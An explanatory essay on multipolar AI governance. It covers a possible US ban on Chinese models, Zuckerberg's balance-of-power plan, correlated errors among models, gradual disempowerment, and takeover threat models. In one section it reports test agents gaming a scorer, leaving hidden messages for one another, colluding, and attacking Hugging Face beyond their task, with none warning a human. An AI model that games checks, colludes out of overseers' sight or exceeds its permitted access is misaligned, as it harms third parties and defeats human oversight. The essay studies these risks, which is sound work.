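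In November, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb said that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers, which keeps its data away from China. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

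Public pressure might steer large companies away from Chinese models without any ban. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough regulatory risk to make banks and other regulated firms avoid them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes his warning that frightening the big cloud companies too would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers". He is probably right, and the government would also find those providers harder to supervise.

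Congress may now do more. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bipartisan pressure for tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. The FRONTIER Act has not passed, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if this Congress ends in early January without a vote. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, but she has not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

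### If Washington banned Kimi K3

If the United States blacklisted Moonshot and told American cloud companies to stop hosting Kimi K3, most American businesses that use the model would switch to another, especially if they were liable for anything that went wrong. Moonshot would lose customers, and tighter chip controls might delay its next model. These powers are substantial enough to change which models most Americans use.

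But a company in Germany could keep running Kimi K3 on its own servers, and Alibaba's ModelScope could keep offering the weights. A would-be attacker in Ohio could download them there or use a copy he already had. The Chinese government, unlike the US government, could forbid Moonshot to publish its next model, but neither government could recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people already had.

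## Would many competing AI systems stay under human control?

Laws about AI models help only while people can enforce them. If AI systems become far more capable than the officials who supervise them, Zuckerberg would rely on a balance of power among the systems. This balance requires systems of roughly equal strength that don't all make the same mistakes. Even then, competition among them might leave people with little influence.

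### A system that improves itself

In Meta's August letter, Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest problem, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. He writes that a laboratory has to devote substantial compute to this or fall behind. He then imagines a self-improving system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity.

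If that system has 2 of every 100 units of the world's compute and uses them 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, its 2 units do the work of 200, while everyone else has 98. More generally, a system with a share *s* of the world's compute and *m* times everyone else's efficiency can do more work than all the others combined if *s* is greater than 1/(*m* + 1).

| Advantage in efficiency | Share of compute needed to outweigh everyone else |
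|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |

Google, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, would need only slightly more than a threefold advantage. The sum also adds everyone else's units together, as if they were a single team. If seven companies that distrust one another each hold an equal share of the other 98 units, the leader has 200 units and each of them has 14.

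A system that outweighs everyone else would not necessarily defeat them. Extra thinking often brings diminishing returns, and a system that can design a better factory still has to wait for somebody to build it. Rivals also improve. If they become ten times as efficient in the same period, they have 980 units to the leader's 200.

A lot depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that language-model algorithms were becoming roughly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a four-month lead gives a company a 1.4-fold advantage, which its rivals can make up with more chips. If self-improvement raised efficiency 100-fold in a year, the same lead would give a 4.6-fold advantage, and if the 100-fold gain took only four months, the advantage would be 100-fold.

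### A majority of compute or a majority of intelligence?

Zuckerberg writes that the simplest solution is for several laboratories to reach self-improvement at about the same time. He doesn't want to depend on this, because he sees no reason to expect systems that people don't direct to be benevolent. He therefore wants people to direct the "significant majority" of intelligence. In his plan, Meta and like-minded companies would build enough compute to keep up on self-improvement while committing the significant majority of it to people's own goals.

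But people could direct most of the compute and still direct little of the intelligence if the self-improving system is 100 times as efficient. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of the compute and the system has the other 10 per cent. People then have 90 units of intelligence and the system has 1,000, so people direct only about 8 per cent of the total. For people to direct 80 per cent, the system could have no more than about a quarter of 1 per cent of the compute. By Zuckerberg's argument, a laboratory that used so little compute for self-improvement would probably fall behind.

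He could answer that Meta would put each improvement into everyone's agents. If it did so immediately, the difference in efficiency would disappear and a majority of compute would be enough. But a careful company would want to test a redesigned model before giving it to billions of people, and the longer it tested, the longer the self-improving system would stay ahead of the agents that are supposed to check it.

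The letter names nobody outside the laboratories to measure these shares or punish a company that cheats. An inspector could estimate a data centre's size from its electricity use, but would struggle to tell whether the company was using the chips to answer users' questions or to train a successor. The two uses also overlap. If an engineer at Meta asks her personal agent to speed up Meta's training code, she is pursuing her own goals and also helping AI improve itself.

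Intelligence is even harder to measure than compute. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely next words. Lower scores mean better predictions. OpenAI wants to use perplexity and other tests to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. Altman, who wrote the post with Greg Brockman, called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

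Such a limit would deal with a runaway system more directly than a balance of power, because it would apply to the leader however weak its rivals were. But perplexity describes a single model, regardless of how many copies are running, so it can't show who directs most of the world's intelligence. Enforcement is also a problem. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

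### Do different models make different mistakes?

Suppose three AI systems check a fourth system's plan, and each has a 10 per cent chance of missing a hidden danger. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. If they always make the same mistakes, all three miss it once in ten cases, so the second and third checkers add no protection.

Current models are only partly independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even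 when they came from different companies. If this continues, rival systems will become less independent as they improve.

Models that make similar mistakes are less able to check each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It also marked down stronger models for correct answers when its own answers were wrong. A weaker AI supervising a stronger one would therefore miss some real faults and object to some good decisions.

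In a simulated job market, 20 companies each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of this agreement is justified, since a weak candidate should do badly everywhere, but an applicant whom the models all wrongly rank low can't avoid the error by applying to another company.

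Taking a vote among models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. This suggests using rival models to raise alarms instead of letting the majority decide. A person would look into any serious disagreement, though there would be a great many to look into.

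These figures probably exaggerate the problem a little. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that flaws in the test caused some of the agreement on the 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The studies also measure mistaken beliefs, and two systems can make the same mistake about Colombian law without having the same goals. How AI systems behave when they interact is better evidence of whether they would side with one another against people.

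### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face grew out of hacking exercises that OpenAI was using to test tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw, but a design mistake made this impossible in perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages on a shared server that supplied software.

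Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. The agents were trying to cheat the exercises' automatic scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90 per cent joined in.

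The agents did check one another to some extent. They gave one another vetoes, put particular agents in charge of shared tools and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent impersonated another. But these checks protected the agents' joint project, not the company they were attacking. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it would help the others. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something.

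Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove they had succeeded. But they all wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they did not submit the codes. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone. Hundreds of agents shared ideas for days without correcting the mistake.

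At least one agent refused to take part. But according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, METR found no evidence that any agent had tried to warn a human, although three had considered it. Hugging Face, not another agent, eventually locked the intruders out.

About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They faced similar exercises and the same scorer, and OpenAI had trained some of its agents to collaborate. The case is therefore strong evidence about how copies behave, but little evidence about how rival systems would. If Google had built an agent to guard Hugging Face, that agent would have had no obvious reason to join the attack. Sol agents produced about 10 per cent of the transcripts in the investigators' main set but made up only about 5 per cent of the attackers. Sol may therefore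 have been less willing than the internal model to attack, or fewer Sol agents may have been running when the attack began.

Under Zuckerberg's plan, a billion personal agents running on one Meta model would also be copies. Their owners would want different things, which should make the agents less united than OpenAI's were. But if the agents ever had a common reason to evade Meta's limits, nobody could count on some of them to report the others.

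The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) pointed out that this was one of the models that had taken part. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". They also found that it often accepted an attacker's point of view uncritically. Hugging Face, by contrast, had used a Chinese company's model to study its own break-in. Having several developers makes independent checks easier to get, even if their models share more mistakes than people would like.

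### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if rival AI systems check one another and none ever seizes power. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because both need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so most businesses need people both as staff and as customers.

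If AI does the work, people lose most of their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. Strikes no longer hurt employers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. These changes reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against laws that would protect workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may get richer while directing less and less of what happens. Suppose people direct 95 per cent of the economy and their part grows by 3 per cent a year, while the AI-directed part grows by 30 per cent. After 20 years, the part people direct is 80 per cent larger but makes up only 15 per cent of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and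 energy until many people can't afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is very rich.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had told a similar story in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. "Multipolar" means having several centres of power. In his story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and it works so well that it gradually replaces the managers and then the chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and lose customers. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in deals too fast and complicated for regulators to follow. People enjoy cheap goods for years, and by the time they realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking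 water and breathable air.

No company in Critch's story has to want this. If one board refuses to automate, a competitor takes its business and the outcome is the same. This is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's argument, because he relies on competition to keep power in check. Rival companies do stop one another from charging too much, but in Critch's story they also take business from any company that waits for a human to approve its decisions, so competition takes control away from people.

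Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the story goes so badly only if the AI systems are already failing their owners. Faithful systems would warn their owners of the danger and help them negotiate a way out. This is a good objection to the ending in which everyone dies, but it is less reassuring to people who own no shares, because the companies could serve their owners faithfully and still leave everybody else without influence.

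Zuckerberg argues in his letter that people will still have jobs because compute will always be finite, so it will be used for whatever is most valuable and other work will be left to humans. This is an argument from comparative advantage. It shows that people would have something to do, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents' worth of compute, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than ten cents for it. The 100-fold gain in efficiency that Zuckerberg gives as an example would make that compute much cheaper unless demand for it rose just as fast.

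*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual accounts also depend on the assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did a tenth of the essential work, those people could have great bargaining power, as dockworkers do when they close a port. Governments that don't depend on workers' taxes also vary a lot. Norway stayed democratic after it became rich from oil, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country, so it is only a partial test.

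### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson thinks law can protect people even when machines do nearly everything. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, he argued that whether robots obey the law matters more than whether they share our values. People could live on their investments, as retired people do among younger and more capable workers who don't rob them. Robots would need property rights to keep peace among themselves, and they would put that peace at risk if they took people's property.

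In 2019 Hanson answered Christiano's earlier story of gradual loss of control. Economists have long studied the problem of dealing with agents, such as lawyers and doctors, who know more than the people they work for. Hanson saw nothing in this research to suggest that the problem gets worse as the agent gets smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the research offers little evidence about agents far more intelligent than their employers, and usually assumes that courts will enforce contracts, though a gradual loss of control could weaken those courts.

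The historical record is also mixed on whether property rights protect the weak. European settlers in North America had strong property law among themselves, yet they took most of the land from the people who already lived there because they treated them as outside that system. AI-run institutions might treat humans the same way. Hanson's argument is stronger if people own a lot from the start and have traded with the AI systems for a long time, but property rights would do little for someone who has no investments.

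Hanson also doubts that losing control would be as bad as it sounds. Every generation leaves the world to descendants with unfamiliar values, and he regards AI as another kind of descendant. He therefore disagrees with Kulveit and Critch more about how much losing control matters than about whether it will happen. Altman rejects a gradual handover to AI and says that avoiding one means dealing with competitive pressure, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but he sees strong forces pushing toward it, thinks nobody has a good alternative, and says that rejecting it is not a plan.

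### Buterin's hope of merging with AI

Buterin already suspected in *My techno-optimism* that a balance among many superintelligent AIs would be unstable. His suspicion came from Ethereum, whose developers have tried for years to stop any one program or group from dominating the network. He also feared that even kind AIs would keep people as pets.

His alternative is to keep people involved in the process, at first with tools that need frequent human guidance. He hopes that brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain and may also send signals back, will eventually let people and machines exchange information much faster. Later, people might merge with AI more completely, perhaps even by running a copy of their mind on a computer. They would then be part of the superintelligence and would not need to control it from outside.

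Keeping AI under human control is difficult because people are slow. Suppose an AI takes a tenth of a second for each step of a task, and a person takes ten seconds to approve one. If she approves every step, the work takes about 100 times as long as it would without her. If an implant lets her approve a step in half a second, the work takes six times as long. If she takes the full ten seconds but approves only every hundredth step, it takes twice as long. How often people have to approve steps therefore matters at least as much as how fast they approve them, and designers can reduce the number of approvals without using implants.

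Brain implants also need much more development. In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. AI could speed up implant research, but it would speed up its own development at the same time.

Even a fast connection keeps people involved only if they contribute something. For some years after computers first beat the world chess champion, a good player with a computer could beat a computer alone. Now the human adds very little and can easily make things worse. A company that employed merged workers would be tempted, like the companies in Critch's story, to remove the human part once it slowed the rest down. People could keep their role by law or because they value human decisions for their own sake, but competitors would have a reason to break that rule.

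Implants could also create a new kind of central control. A company that supplied and updated them might learn more about its customers than any phone maker does, and might be able to influence what they think. A decentralist would want people to have the ability to inspect the device and switch it off. People who refused surgery would also need another way to keep a say in what happens.

### Who could stop a race?

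Superintelligence may force people to make choices that last for centuries, such as how far to alter human beings or who may use the resources of other planets. Nobody knows the right answers yet. If power is dispersed, no single ruler can permanently impose a mistake on the whole world, and countries can learn from each other's terrible choices.

Dispersed power protects people from bad choices much better than from outcomes that nobody chose. If ten developers agree to stop a dangerous race, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all ten stop is 60 per cent. With 30 developers it is 21 per cent. A single controller could stop on its own, but if it preferred to carry on, nobody could make it stop.

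Many of the people building AI seem to want a way to slow down together. Platformer reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among them. Their employers can't easily slow down alone, because each would fall behind the others.

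A shared mechanism for pausing AI, such as Buterin's hardware pause, could stop a race if the danger were sudden. It would be harder to use against a gradual loss of control, because there may never be a moment that looks like an emergency, and each step may make somebody richer. People would also need to set up the mechanism while companies and governments still depend on them, because they would have little bargaining power afterwards.
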